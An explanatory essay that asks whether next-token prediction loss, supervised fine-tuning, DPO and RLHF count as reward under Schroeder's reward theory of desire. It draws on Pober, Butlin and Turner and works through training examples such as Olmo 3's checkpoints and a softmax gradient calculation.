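# Do prediction loss, supervised training and direct preference optimization count as reward?

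## What does the reward theory of desire claim, and why does training matter to it?

The reward theory of desire, from the philosophy of mind, claims that to want something is to treat it as a reward. "Reward" here is a technical term from the study of learning. It means whatever sets off a kind of learning in which good outcomes strengthen the behaviour that led to them and bad outcomes weaken it. Timothy Schroeder developed the theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, builds an account of virtue and blame on it. The most widely held theory of desire connects it with action instead, so that wanting tea is, roughly, being disposed to get some.

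If the reward theory is right, whether a system has desires depends on how it learns, and its behaviour and feelings don't settle the question. Three language models could give the same useful answer to a question about a wine stain after being trained in different ways. The first is a base model, which has only learned to predict the next word of existing text. The second has also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model on fixed pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The third has gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which another program scores answers that the model itself has just written. A holder of the reward theory might still say that the RLHF model wants something and the base model wants nothing. The DPO model is harder to classify because its training involves preferences but no separate reward.

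### From reinforcement to desire

Schroeder started from the work of his dissertation adviser, Fred Dretske. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asked what a person's reasons can still explain if neurons explain every movement of the body. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates Dretske's answer with a thermostat. When the temperature in the house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the drop triggers the heater. It triggers the heater and not the washing machine because someone once connected the wires that way. Dretske thought that learning connects an animal's inner states to its movements in a similar way. Suppose some state inside a rat indicates that a lever is within reach, and pressing the lever brings food. After enough trials, that state comes to cause the pressing. Dretske identified a "pure desire" for a result with the tendency of such links to form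 when a movement brings that result about. The rat's desire for food is therefore its tendency to form these links when a movement brings food.

Ludwig thought Dretske's account of belief too rigid and held that similar criticisms apply to desire. A man who believes that you have insulted him may do nothing, hit back or start planning to embarrass you in public, depending on his temper and on everything else he believes and wants. No single link from an inner state to a movement can capture this variety.

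According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Dretske did not offer a full theory of desire, but he held that desires determine which states of affairs drive reward-based learning. Schroeder went further and identified desire with that driving role. In his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, whatever behaviour that learning shapes. Because the theory doesn't tie desire to a fixed movement, it somewhat weakens Ludwig's complaint.

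### What it is to constitute something as a reward

According to Arpaly and Schroeder, to have an intrinsic desire that P, where P is some state of affairs, is "to constitute P as a reward". Pober (2024) quotes and amends this definition in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. The verb is "constitute" because nothing is a reward by itself. Cake can be a reward for one person and not another because the people differ. To constitute P as a reward is to be organised so that representing P as the case contributes to a reward signal, a signal that strengthens or weakens whatever led to an outcome according to how good the outcome was.

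An animal's reward system continually uses what the animal perceives and remembers to compute how much reward to expect in the next moment. It also registers how much reward is arriving now, partly from signals inside the body. The reward signal is the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward expected a moment earlier, called the reward prediction error. If a monkey expects 2 arbitrary units of reward and gets juice worth 5, the error is +3, and the behaviour that got the juice becomes more likely. If nothing arrives, the error is −2 and the behaviour becomes less likely. Schroeder located the system in a circuit that joins dopamine-releasing cells of the midbrain to the basal ganglia, though Pober notes that neuroscientists have questioned whether this circuit computes reward.

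Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His more experienced partner moves towards him, he makes a matching step back, the partner smiles and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the step back becomes likelier next time, and the smile has served as a reward, though nobody gave him a prize. The theory then implies that Juan wanted the smile, even if he was not thinking about smiles. On Pober's reading, Juan probably wanted it only as a sign of something he wanted for its own sake, such as his partner's approval.

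Philosophers call a desire for something for its own sake *intrinsic*. An *instrumental* desire is for a means to something else, like wanting the bus because it goes to the beach. Juan's desire for the smile fits neither label well. Arpaly and Schroeder call it a *realizer* desire, which is a desire for a particular instance of what one wants in general. Their theory covers only intrinsic desire, because they think the other sorts follow from intrinsic desires plus beliefs.

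The theory is also about *standing* desires, which a person keeps even while asleep. An *occurrent* desire is one that is affecting the mind right now. Pober compares a standing desire to a light bulb with a switch. The switch is a representation of the thing wanted, and the light is the learning signal. The desire is the bulb, which stays connected even if nobody touches the switch for months.

These limits create a difficulty. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that hunger varies with appetite, so Schroeder has to treat a desire for food as merely instrumental, serving a standing desire for steady blood sugar and the like. A hungry child who reaches for a roll would then want it only as a means to this balance, which the reviewer finds implausible. The reviewer also suspects that Schroeder shifts between two meanings of "reward". In ordinary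 speech a reward is something one deserves or works towards, while the sense in which a reward is a cause of reinforcement dates from twentieth-century behaviourist psychology. Even if getting a reward in the ordinary sense means getting something one desires, a theory of reinforcement may not reveal the nature of desire. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies on the word "reward", but Schroeder has another argument, which starts from the brain.

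### Why start from learning?

The case for the reward theory begins with problems for the action-based theory, on which wanting P is being disposed to bring P about. Warren Quinn (1993) imagined a man, Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. On a more careful version, wanting P is being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring P about. Against this version, Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief itself makes him serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. People also seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never to have been born. Defenders of the action theory can class this last case as a wish, and can deal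 with the tennis player by defining desires as states whose function is to produce action.

On the reward theory, whether Radioman has a desire depends on whether a radio's coming on produces a reward signal in him. Arpaly and Schroeder assume that his mere disposition to turn on radios comes without this signal, so he has no desire. In a footnote, Pober raises the variant of a Radioman whose reward system does generate the signal when radios come on, but who is otherwise unchanged. The theory seems to credit him with a desire, which may be hard to accept for a reader who found it obvious that the original Radioman had none. A language model with a reward signal in its training and no feelings would be in much the same position.

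Arpaly and Schroeder accept such verdicts because of their method, which Schroeder calls natural kindism. One starts with the effects that people associate with desire (going after things, enjoying them, thinking about them) and looks in the brain for their cause. If a single kind of thing causes them, and scientists find that kind useful for explanation and prediction, then desire is that thing, much as water turned out to be H₂O. If two unrelated things cause them, then "desire" is like "jade", a name that covers two different minerals. Schroeder finds that one structure, the reward system, causes action, pleasure and some aspects of thought and attention, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning. Desire is then that learning mechanism. Because action and pleasure are effects of desire, desire can exist without them.

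So a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel could still have desires, provided that it represents things and learns in the right way. Tan's Brown University thesis, *Can machines have desires?*, supports this with one example of reward without action and another of reward without pleasure. The first is Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary beings that delight in sunshine and dread storms but cannot act. Sunshine seems to be a reward for them, although it cannot strengthen any behaviour. The second is an experiment in which hospitalised heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose that they rated worthless and reported no pleasure from. They would not do it for salt water. The experiment shows motivation without reported pleasure, but Tan's claim that the morphine also worked as a reward, in the sense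 that involves learning, is an interpretation, though a natural one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks learning-based theories last for plausibility before one looks at the evidence, since nobody acquires the idea of desire by hearing about reward-based learning. Arpaly and Schroeder concede that unconsciously responding to P as a reward "does not sound very much like intrinsically ..." (quoted in Koi, *Review of In Praise of Desire*), but reply that science sometimes turns up surprises about familiar things. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions their evidence. People with Parkinson's disease, whose dopamine system is failing, lose their motivation to act, and Arpaly and Schroeder count this in their favour. The review objects that this may show only that all desires reach action through that system. Some desires could arise elsewhere,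 for instance from judgements about what would be best, and still depend on the dopamine system to produce action. Reward learning would then be one source of desire among several, and a system without reward learning might still want things.

On the reward theory, a machine could have desires without having feelings. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2026) assumes otherwise when it says that language models do not want anything because they are not sentient. Tan also holds that dopamine is only how animals happen to do the job, and that a program could do it by other means. Tan's candidate is the actor-critic design, standard in reinforcement learning, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

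### Pober's amendment

Jeremy Pober accepts the method but thinks desire should be tied to expected reward, not to received reward as Arpaly and Schroeder propose. In one of his examples, Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting, but she eats some to be polite and loves them. In another, Homer buys a chocolate bar that he adored as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it turns out to be far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted the bar since childhood. Pober thinks both conclusions are wrong, though he grants that Arpaly and Schroeder can explain them away. For example, they could say that Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and did not know that frog legs do.

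Pober's main argument concerns timing. He illustrates the reward system with an experiment that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1992. Monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials their dopamine cells fired when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned the task, the cells fired at the light and no longer at the juice, which had stopped being a surprise. Desire has to move a creature to get something, so it has to be active before the creature has the thing. Only the expectation of reward is active then. Pober concludes that to desire P is to expect, through the reward system and not merely through belief, that P will be rewarding.

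This argument is hard to fault as a claim about occurrent desires. To extend it to standing desires, Pober needs the further premise that a standing desire is the resting state of whatever motivates action. Arpaly and Schroeder can reject that premise, because they treat motivation as merely an effect of desire. They had also already considered and rejected his view, arguing that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that tomorrow will be sunny in Boston, and differ only in what one ought to do with it. If it rains, I should give up the belief, whereas the desire would give me a reason to switch on a machine that controlled the weather, if I had one.

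### How a language model learns

An animal's reward system is part of its brain and works throughout its life. A language model does its lasting learning while developers train it, so applying the theory to a model requires looking at how training works. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training changes by gradient descent. A program computes how each weight affects a measure of error, called the *loss*, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

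The first stage of training is pretraining, on a very large body of existing text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), give the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. The model receives the sentence about unhappy families without its last word and produces a probability for every possible next word. Gradient descent then raises the probability of "way". The loss is the next-token cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or a piece of one). Goldstein and Levinstein write that pretraining in essence rewards models for good predictions. Whether this is literally true depends on what makes a training signal a reward.

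After pretraining, a base model has a great deal of knowledge but little ability to use it on request. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it with the same loss on a smaller set of chosen example answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this work, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, fine-tuning gives it form and preference tuning gives it taste.

In RLHF, the preferences come from people who compare answers. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. Under the usual rule, given in Lambert's *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, the probability of preferring the first answer is the logistic function of its score minus the second's. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means about a 73 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer. The language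 model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert warns that this process treats human preferences as rewards, although they are unstable, depend on context and do not obviously reduce to a single number.

Developers also use reinforcement learning without human preferences. Where a computer can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, the check supplies the reward. All reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, a limit that training on example answers does not have. On Pober's version of the theory, the choice of algorithm also matters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older standard, trains a critic that estimates the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now in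 wide use, drops the critic, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes, and compares each answer with others that the model wrote to the same prompt.

Like RLHF, DPO starts from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop, according to the overview in *Large Language Models* (2026). It trains on the pairs directly, adjusting the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Whether a reward is implicit in the DPO formula is a mathematical question.

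### What current models go through

Recent technical reports describe training that starts with pretraining and ends with reinforcement learning, but they differ on the stages in between. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes what follows pretraining as increasingly elaborate pipelines. The typical recipe in *WildTrace* is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The stages in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) are data preparation, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without DPO. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work.

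*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, considered DPO for teaching open-ended quality but chose reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the reward would act on answers the model had just produced and not on a fixed set. Commercial laboratories disclose less, and Lambert calls industrial RLHF closed. Still, it is now unusual for a finished model with a published recipe to have had no reinforcement learning.

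Unfinished models are easier to find. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and reported in *Olmo 3* (2025) that performance improved at each stage. It also ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, skipping the two stages in between. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-weight model, which fall into the following groups.

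| Versions of Olmo 3 7B | Number | Training after pretraining | Any reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | None | No |
| Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT | 2 | Supervised fine-tuning | No |
| Think-DPO, Instruct-DPO | 2 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | No |
| Think, Instruct | 2 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Yes |
| RL-Zero | 6 | Reinforcement learning only | Yes |

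Five of the 13 have had no reinforcement learning, and together with the finished versions they come close to the three models with the wine stain, though the finished versions' last stage of training uses rewards from automatic checks, whereas RLHF uses human preferences. The versions share one base model, so differences between them come from the later training. However, the fine-tuning set for the Instruct versions, about 2.2 million examples, includes answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI uses RLHF on its chat models. An Instruct version of Olmo 3 that has never received a reward has therefore learned in part by imitating models that have.

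## What makes a training signal a reward?

The Olmo 3 version that stopped after supervised fine-tuning was trained with a numerical loss, but nobody scored its answers, so it seems natural to say that it never received a reward. Whether such a number is a reward depends on what it does during learning, not on what engineers call it. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several criteria.

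### Scores and corrections

Suppose an archer shoots at a target she can't see. One coach calls out a score after each arrow, such as "7 out of 10", and another calls out a correction, such as "aim two degrees left". The score is *evaluative* feedback, which rates what the learner did without identifying what would have been best. After a 7, the archer doesn't know whether an 8 lies to the left or the right, or whether 7 is the best possible score in this wind, so she has to vary her aim and see what happens. The correction is *instructive* feedback, which gives the right output. In its purest form, instruction is the same whatever the learner did, as in "the right angle is 31 degrees". "Two degrees left" is that angle minus her own. A loss also combines a fixed target with the gap between the target and the output, which is one reason people disagree about whether it is a kind of score.

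Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate learning from evaluation with someone who walks around looking for mobile phone reception. The signal bars show how good the current spot is but not where to go next. The walker chooses which spots to try, whereas a supervised learner gets examples chosen by someone else. The walker also has to try worse spots to find out which is best, while someone looking up "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop on seeing the name. The walker learns by remembering the good spot and going straight back to it for the next call.

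Barto and Dietterich also point out that one can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by defining a reward that is larger when the loss is smaller. This suggests that supervised learning is a special case of reinforcement learning and that a loss is a reward with its sign flipped. One could even define reinforcement learning as any training on a numerical objective. Supervised learning would then be the special case in which the information the algorithm receives doesn't depend on its behaviour.

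But converting a label into a reward throws information away. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and in ordinary training each picture comes with its label, such as "panda". If the system instead named one category at a time and found out only whether it was right, it would need about 500 blind guesses on average to find the label, even without repeating itself. Barto and Dietterich remark that it isn't clear why anyone would want to make the problem harder in this way. So being able to rewrite a loss as a reward doesn't show that the loss was already working as a reward. To apply a theory about the causal role of reward, we have to look at the training process that actually took place.

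Barto and Dietterich think there is no general way to convert reinforcement learning to supervised learning. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) see a closer connection in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, though rewards are still used to determine which data are good. Langford and Zadrozny relate the performance of reinforcement learning to that of classification but do not equate the two. They write that a system may predict the right things well and still not have solved *temporal credit assignment*, the problem of working out how past actions contributed to a later reward.

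### Butlin's account of agency

Credit assignment is central to the account of agency in Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). Butlin, a philosopher, asks whether machine learning researchers are right to call reinforcement learning systems "agents" but not image classifiers. He starts from Dretske's account of learning, on which a rat's lever-pressing counts as an action because learning has connected it to an inner state that correlates with the lever's presence, and has done so because of that correlation.

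But AlexNet meets the same conditions. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects the pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet is an agent, because it has a function, as a heart does, but doesn't pursue anything. He concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. This argument rests on an intuition about AlexNet, and a follower of Dretske who doesn't share it could accept that image classifiers act.

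Butlin then identifies two differences between AlexNet's training and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for the input just given, whereas a reinforcement learner receives only a number and an observation of its new situation. A supervised system's outputs also have no effect on which inputs come next. AlexNet's answer for one picture doesn't change which picture it gets next, whereas a chess move changes the position in which the player has to choose the next move.

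His main example is Q-learning, the method behind a system that learned to play Atari games with the game score as its reward. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow in total if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the best action there according to the system's current estimates. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This fuller form of the reward prediction error is the reward received, plus what the system now expects, minus what it had expected.

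A game with two doors illustrates the point of Butlin's diagram. The left door gives 2 points and leads nowhere. The right door gives no points but leads to a room with a chest, and opening the chest gives 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity the system moves each estimate by the whole error. The first time it takes the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so it learns nothing about the door. When it then opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 10. The next time it takes the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the right door is now 9, while the estimate for the left is at most 2. The system will therefore choose the right door, because it leads to the chest.

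Butlin treats sensitivity to *instrumental value* as the mark of agency. On his view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning. Information about how its outputs affect its later inputs must influence that process, and the process must work to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. Both the learning and the promotion of feedback over episodes are required. A robot programmed to run efficiently through one maze takes each turn to reach the exit, but it doesn't qualify as an agent because it hasn't learned to do so.

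The learning doesn't have to be as explicit as in Q-learning. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many episodes, records the total reward that followed each choice and favours the choices with the higher averages. It never represents which situation leads to which, but the consequences of its choices still shape what it learns, and Butlin counts it as an agent. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), adds a higher grade of agency for systems that search forward through a model of their environment, which may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

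Some of Butlin's other verdicts in the 2022 paper are less intuitive. He denies that language models trained only on prediction are agents, and that a supervised system that perfectly mimics a reinforcement learner is one. He also denies that most systems that solve *bandit problems* are agents. In these problems, the learner has to find which of several slot machine levers has the highest average payout. It learns from scores by trial and error, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation, so the learner can't exploit its actions' effects on later inputs.

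### Does desire need so much?

The verdict on bandits looks too strict for a theory of desire. Each trial in Schultz's experiment was much like a pull on a slot machine, yet the monkeys' dopamine cells did what the reward theory requires. It would be odd to deny that the monkeys wanted the juice just because the task had only one step.

Butlin could answer that a monkey's way of learning is sensitive to instrumental value even when a particular task doesn't require that sensitivity. This answer doesn't cover a simpler creature whose learning mechanism can only connect a reward to the action just before it. If the creature's own representations of good outcomes drove that mechanism, Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that the creature has desires, and Butlin would have to say that it isn't an agent. Both claims could be true, because Butlin's subject is agency and the reward theory allows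 desire without agency, as with the Weather Watchers.

Even the weaker idea that a reward has to depend on what the learner did is open to question. De Font-Reaulx's 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward* describes a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The unexpected cheese raises the value that the mouse's brain assigns to the sound, even though the mouse did nothing to get the cheese. Psychologists call this classical or Pavlovian conditioning, and Barto and Dietterich contrast it with instrumental conditioning, in which the animal's response affects what happens next. If the reward theory covers both, then a mouse can want cheese without ever having got any by its own actions, as long as cheese sets off the learning signal in its brain.

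### Four tests

Given these disagreements, it is more useful to ask four questions about any training signal, and to note who thinks each one matters, than to rely on a single definition of reward.

A signal passes the *scoring* test if it scores the output rather than stating the right one. The distinction between evaluative and instructive feedback supports this test, and so does Butlin's first contrast between the two kinds of learning. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions because they don't include the test. Anyone who treats supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning would also drop the test.

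The *dependence* test asks whether the signal depends on what the system itself did. This is harder to judge for a loss, because its size always depends on the output. A useful check is to ask what the learner would have found out if it had done something else. If the archer had aimed elsewhere, she would have learned the score for that shot and nothing about this one, whereas being told that the right angle is 31 degrees would have taught her the same thing wherever she aimed. Barto and Dietterich's phone user passes the test in this sense. Butlin also requires that outputs affect later inputs. A reward theorist who counts the mouse's cheese as a reward would require less.

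The *representation* test is whether the system's own representation of an outcome triggers the signal. It comes directly from Schroeder's definition of desire. Machine learning researchers don't need this condition. As Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, the reward in an artificial system comes from outside, because a researcher designs it to communicate what the system should achieve. Animals have no such researcher, and the world doesn't supply a reward for eating an apple, so the animal's own brain has to turn the taste into one. Butlin would drop the test too, since he counts an Atari player as an agent even though its reward comes from the game score.

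Haas would loosen this requirement. On her rival theory, to desire P is to unconsciously attribute either reward or expected value to P. Grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding in itself, but it leads to coffee, so it has expected value, and a person can want to do it. The system still has to attribute one or the other to P, but it needn't treat P as a reward.

A signal passes the *credit* test if it strengthens whatever brought the outcome about, across several steps if necessary. Barto and Dietterich trace the basic idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", the principle that animals become more likely to repeat actions followed by a satisfying state of affairs. The multi-step part comes from Butlin's two reasons for denying agency to bandit learners and classifiers, and from the problem that Langford and Zadrozny say classification leaves unsolved. A theory of reward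 has no obvious need for it. Juan stepped back and his partner smiled a moment later, and the short gap would not make anyone hesitate to call the smile a reward.

### RLHF as a control case

If any language model training involves reward, RLHF does, so it is a good case for checking the tests. The results below apply while the model is still training.

| Test | Question | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Does the signal score the output instead of stating the right one? | Yes |
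| Dependence | Does it depend on what the system itself did? | Yes |
| Representation | Does the system's own representation of an outcome trigger it? | Doubtful |
| Credit | Does it strengthen whatever brought the outcome about, over several steps if need be? | Yes |

RLHF passes the scoring test because the reward model gives each answer a single number, which doesn't show what a better answer would have been. The reward model is usually an adapted language model. According to *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, developers often take a pretrained model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a small network that outputs one value. RLHF passes the dependence test because the reward model scores answers that the model being trained has just written, so an answer that model never writes never gets a score.

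Applying the credit test requires a closer look at how training uses the scores. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes four answers to one prompt, and they score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. Training makes every token of the top answer more likely, in proportion to the 0.4 by which it exceeds the average, and every token of the bottom answer less likely, in proportion to the 0.3 by which it falls below, though GRPO also rescales these differences. The answer that scored 0.5 has no effect. The average serves as the expected reward, much like the expectation in the brain's reward prediction error.

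This is a crude way to assign credit, since a bad sentence in the top answer gets credit along with the good ones. But Monte Carlo control is crude in the same way, and Butlin accepts it. RLHF also seems to meet his condition about effects on later inputs, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, and the final score applies to the whole sequence. If one treats the whole answer as a single action, though, answering one prompt at a time becomes a bandit problem, and it is not clear that Butlin should count the model as an agent. His verdict may therefore depend on how finely one divides the model's behaviour, which is awkward for an account of what is really an agent.

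RLHF has most trouble with representation, because the reward model is a separate network that can produce its score without using anything the language model represents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes such a reward as a stand-in for the designer's preferences over outcomes. On that description, the signal carries people's preferences, not the model's.

Suppose a researcher uses an electrode to activate a rat's dopamine cells every time it turns left, and the rat starts turning left more often. The signal scores the rat's own behaviour and strengthens what came before it, so it passes three of the tests. But the researcher, not the rat's brain, detects the left turn and triggers the signal. On Schroeder's definition, this doesn't make the rat want to turn left for its own sake. Haas could disagree, because the rat's brain will soon attach expected value to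 turning left. A rat that gets cheese for turning left is different, since its own brain converts the cheese into a learning signal. RLHF looks more like the electrode case, in which something outside the learner produces the signal.

One could reply that the language model and the reward model form a single system during training, as the reward circuit and the rest of the brain do. The training set-up as a whole might then have desires, but developers release only the language model. The released model usually lacks the critic used in PPO too, because developers don't need it after training. The critic learns to expect reward, so it might otherwise strengthen the case for desires, particularly on Pober's theory.

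Another idea is to compute the reward from the model's own outputs. *Mirage or Method* (2025) tested such methods on mathematics and logic tasks. One, majority voting, counts an answer as right if most of the model's attempts agree on it, and another rewards the model for being less uncertain. These methods did consistently worse than external rewards. They also don't settle the philosophical question, since a program that counts matching answers isn't the model's representation of a good outcome.

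The scoring, dependence and credit tests seem to help us decide whether a signal is a reward, while the representation test seems to help us decide whose desire, if anyone's, the reward reveals. RLHF clearly involves reward, but it is much less clear that it gives the model desires in Schroeder's sense.

A further difficulty arises after training, when developers stop changing the weights and no more scores arrive. Butlin considers the view that only a system still able to learn is an agent, which would count an untrained system but exclude one whose training is finished. He prefers the view that a frozen system is still an agent because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. This answer is harder for Arpaly and Schroeder to adopt, because their theory is about how a creature is organised now. A sleeping person still has a reward system that would respond if something triggered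 it, but in a frozen RLHF model, the part that produced the learning signal is gone. Unless the network itself contains something similar, the theory seems to imply that any desires the model had ended with its training.

### Teaching signal or target?

A reward could be what changes the learner or what the learner pursues. De Font-Reaulx calls the difficulty of finding one thing in human beings that fills both roles "the puzzle of reward". A reward that teaches should be simple and more or less innate, like the response to sugar, but a reward worth pursuing should be what a person ultimately cares about, such as science or their children.

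De Font-Reaulx rejects two ways of combining the roles. If reward is the innate signal, then love and science are only means of setting it off, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that did so directly. If reward is the achievement of one's goals, such as proving a famous conjecture, it is hard to explain how people acquire new goals, because acquiring them looks like a kind of learning, and learning was supposed to need a goal already. He proposes instead that reward signals are evidence of value rather than value itself, just as a pattern on the retina is evidence of how far away a chair is. Pleasure in a doughnut is evidence of its value, but a person who then reads that it has 600 calories can want it less without tasting anything new. Someone who presses the button is producing misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. The proposal needs the signal to be a fairly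 good guide. De Font-Reaulx admits that if healthy eating is what matters and the signal tracks sugar, learning will not arrive at the right values.

Alex Turner had already separated the two roles for artificial systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button exists, but its training has never strengthened any thought about pressing it, so there is no particular reason to expect it to try. Turner limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, and grants that some other algorithms, with enough exploration, are guaranteed to find whatever gets the most reward.

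Not everyone agrees that these are the exceptions. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *Two notions of a goal* takes a position in between. A trained agent usually doesn't pursue reward itself, but reward is still the measure of success by which it comes to pursue other things. A creature that keeps learning also has to weigh what it wants now against the chance of finding something better, and that trade-off is hard to describe without some quantity the creature is trying to increase. On this view, Turner's picture fits a frozen model better than a person.

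The reward theory requires only that reward teach the agent. Juan wants his partner's smile because the smile sets off the learning signal, but the theory doesn't imply that he wants the signal. People often go from treating reward as what teaches the agent to treating it as what the agent wants. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that textbooks often present the goal a user specifies as the agent's own. It then proposes that an action in a given situation is good for the agent if the reward is positive and bad if it is negative.

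Treating reward as a target also involves assumptions that treating it as a teaching signal doesn't. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the "reward hypothesis", the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the total of a single number. The paper reports a proof that this holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires a definite ranking of any two outcomes, and it is not obvious that people have a definite ranking of, say, happiness and justice. A learning signal can still teach someone who lacks such a ranking.

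For language models, this means that prediction loss isn't ruled out as a reward just because base models don't try to get a low loss. Turner thinks that loss signals, like rewards, reshape a system without becoming its aim, so an RLHF model needn't be trying to get a high score either, and RLHF still involves reward. A model that talks about wanting high scores also needn't have learned from rewards, because it could have picked up that way of talking from the text it was trained to predict.

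## Is next-token prediction loss a reward for predicting well?

A base model has learned only from prediction loss. If that loss is a reward, the model has had more reward-based learning than any animal, because it gets a separate loss for every token of its training text. The arithmetic of one update shows how close the loss comes to being a reward.

### One update, worked out twice

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "She spilled red ink on the contract", and the model has read "She spilled red". For simplicity, assume the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives "wine" a probability of 0.7, "paint" 0.2 and "ink" 0.1. Because the next token is "ink", the loss is minus the natural logarithm of 0.1, which is 2.303. If the model had given "ink" a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.693.

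The model computes the three probabilities from three unrestricted numbers called logits, or scores. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the derivatives. Raising a token's score raises the logarithm of its probability at a rate of 1 minus that probability, and raising another token's score lowers it at a rate equal to the other token's probability. The update that reduces the loss is therefore proportional to −0.7 for "wine", −0.2 for "paint" and +0.9 for "ink", which is the right answer, (0, 0, 1), minus the model's forecast, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Adding these numbers directly to the scores would raise the probability of "ink" from 0.1 to about 0.32. Training instead changes the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps.

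Training could instead use a reward in place of the loss. The model samples one token according to its probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the novel and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, takes the update that would make the sampled token more likely and multiplies it by the reward.

| Token drawn | Chance | Reward | Update to the scores of "wine", "paint", "ink" |
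|---|---|---|---|
| "wine" | 0.7 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "paint" | 0.2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "ink" | 0.1 | 1 | −0.7, −0.2, +0.9 |
| Average | | 0.1 | −0.07, −0.02, +0.09 |

The average update points in the same direction as the pretraining update but is a tenth of the size, because nine in ten sampled tokens are wrong and produce no update.

Practical methods subtract the expected reward, here 0.1, so that misses also produce a small update. A draw of "wine" then earns 0.1 less than expected, and the update is −0.03 for "wine", +0.02 for "paint" and +0.01 for "ink". The average update over many draws stays the same, but this miss raises "paint" twice as much as "ink", although "ink" was right. The reward shows only that "wine" was wrong, whereas the pretraining update is computed from the right answer.

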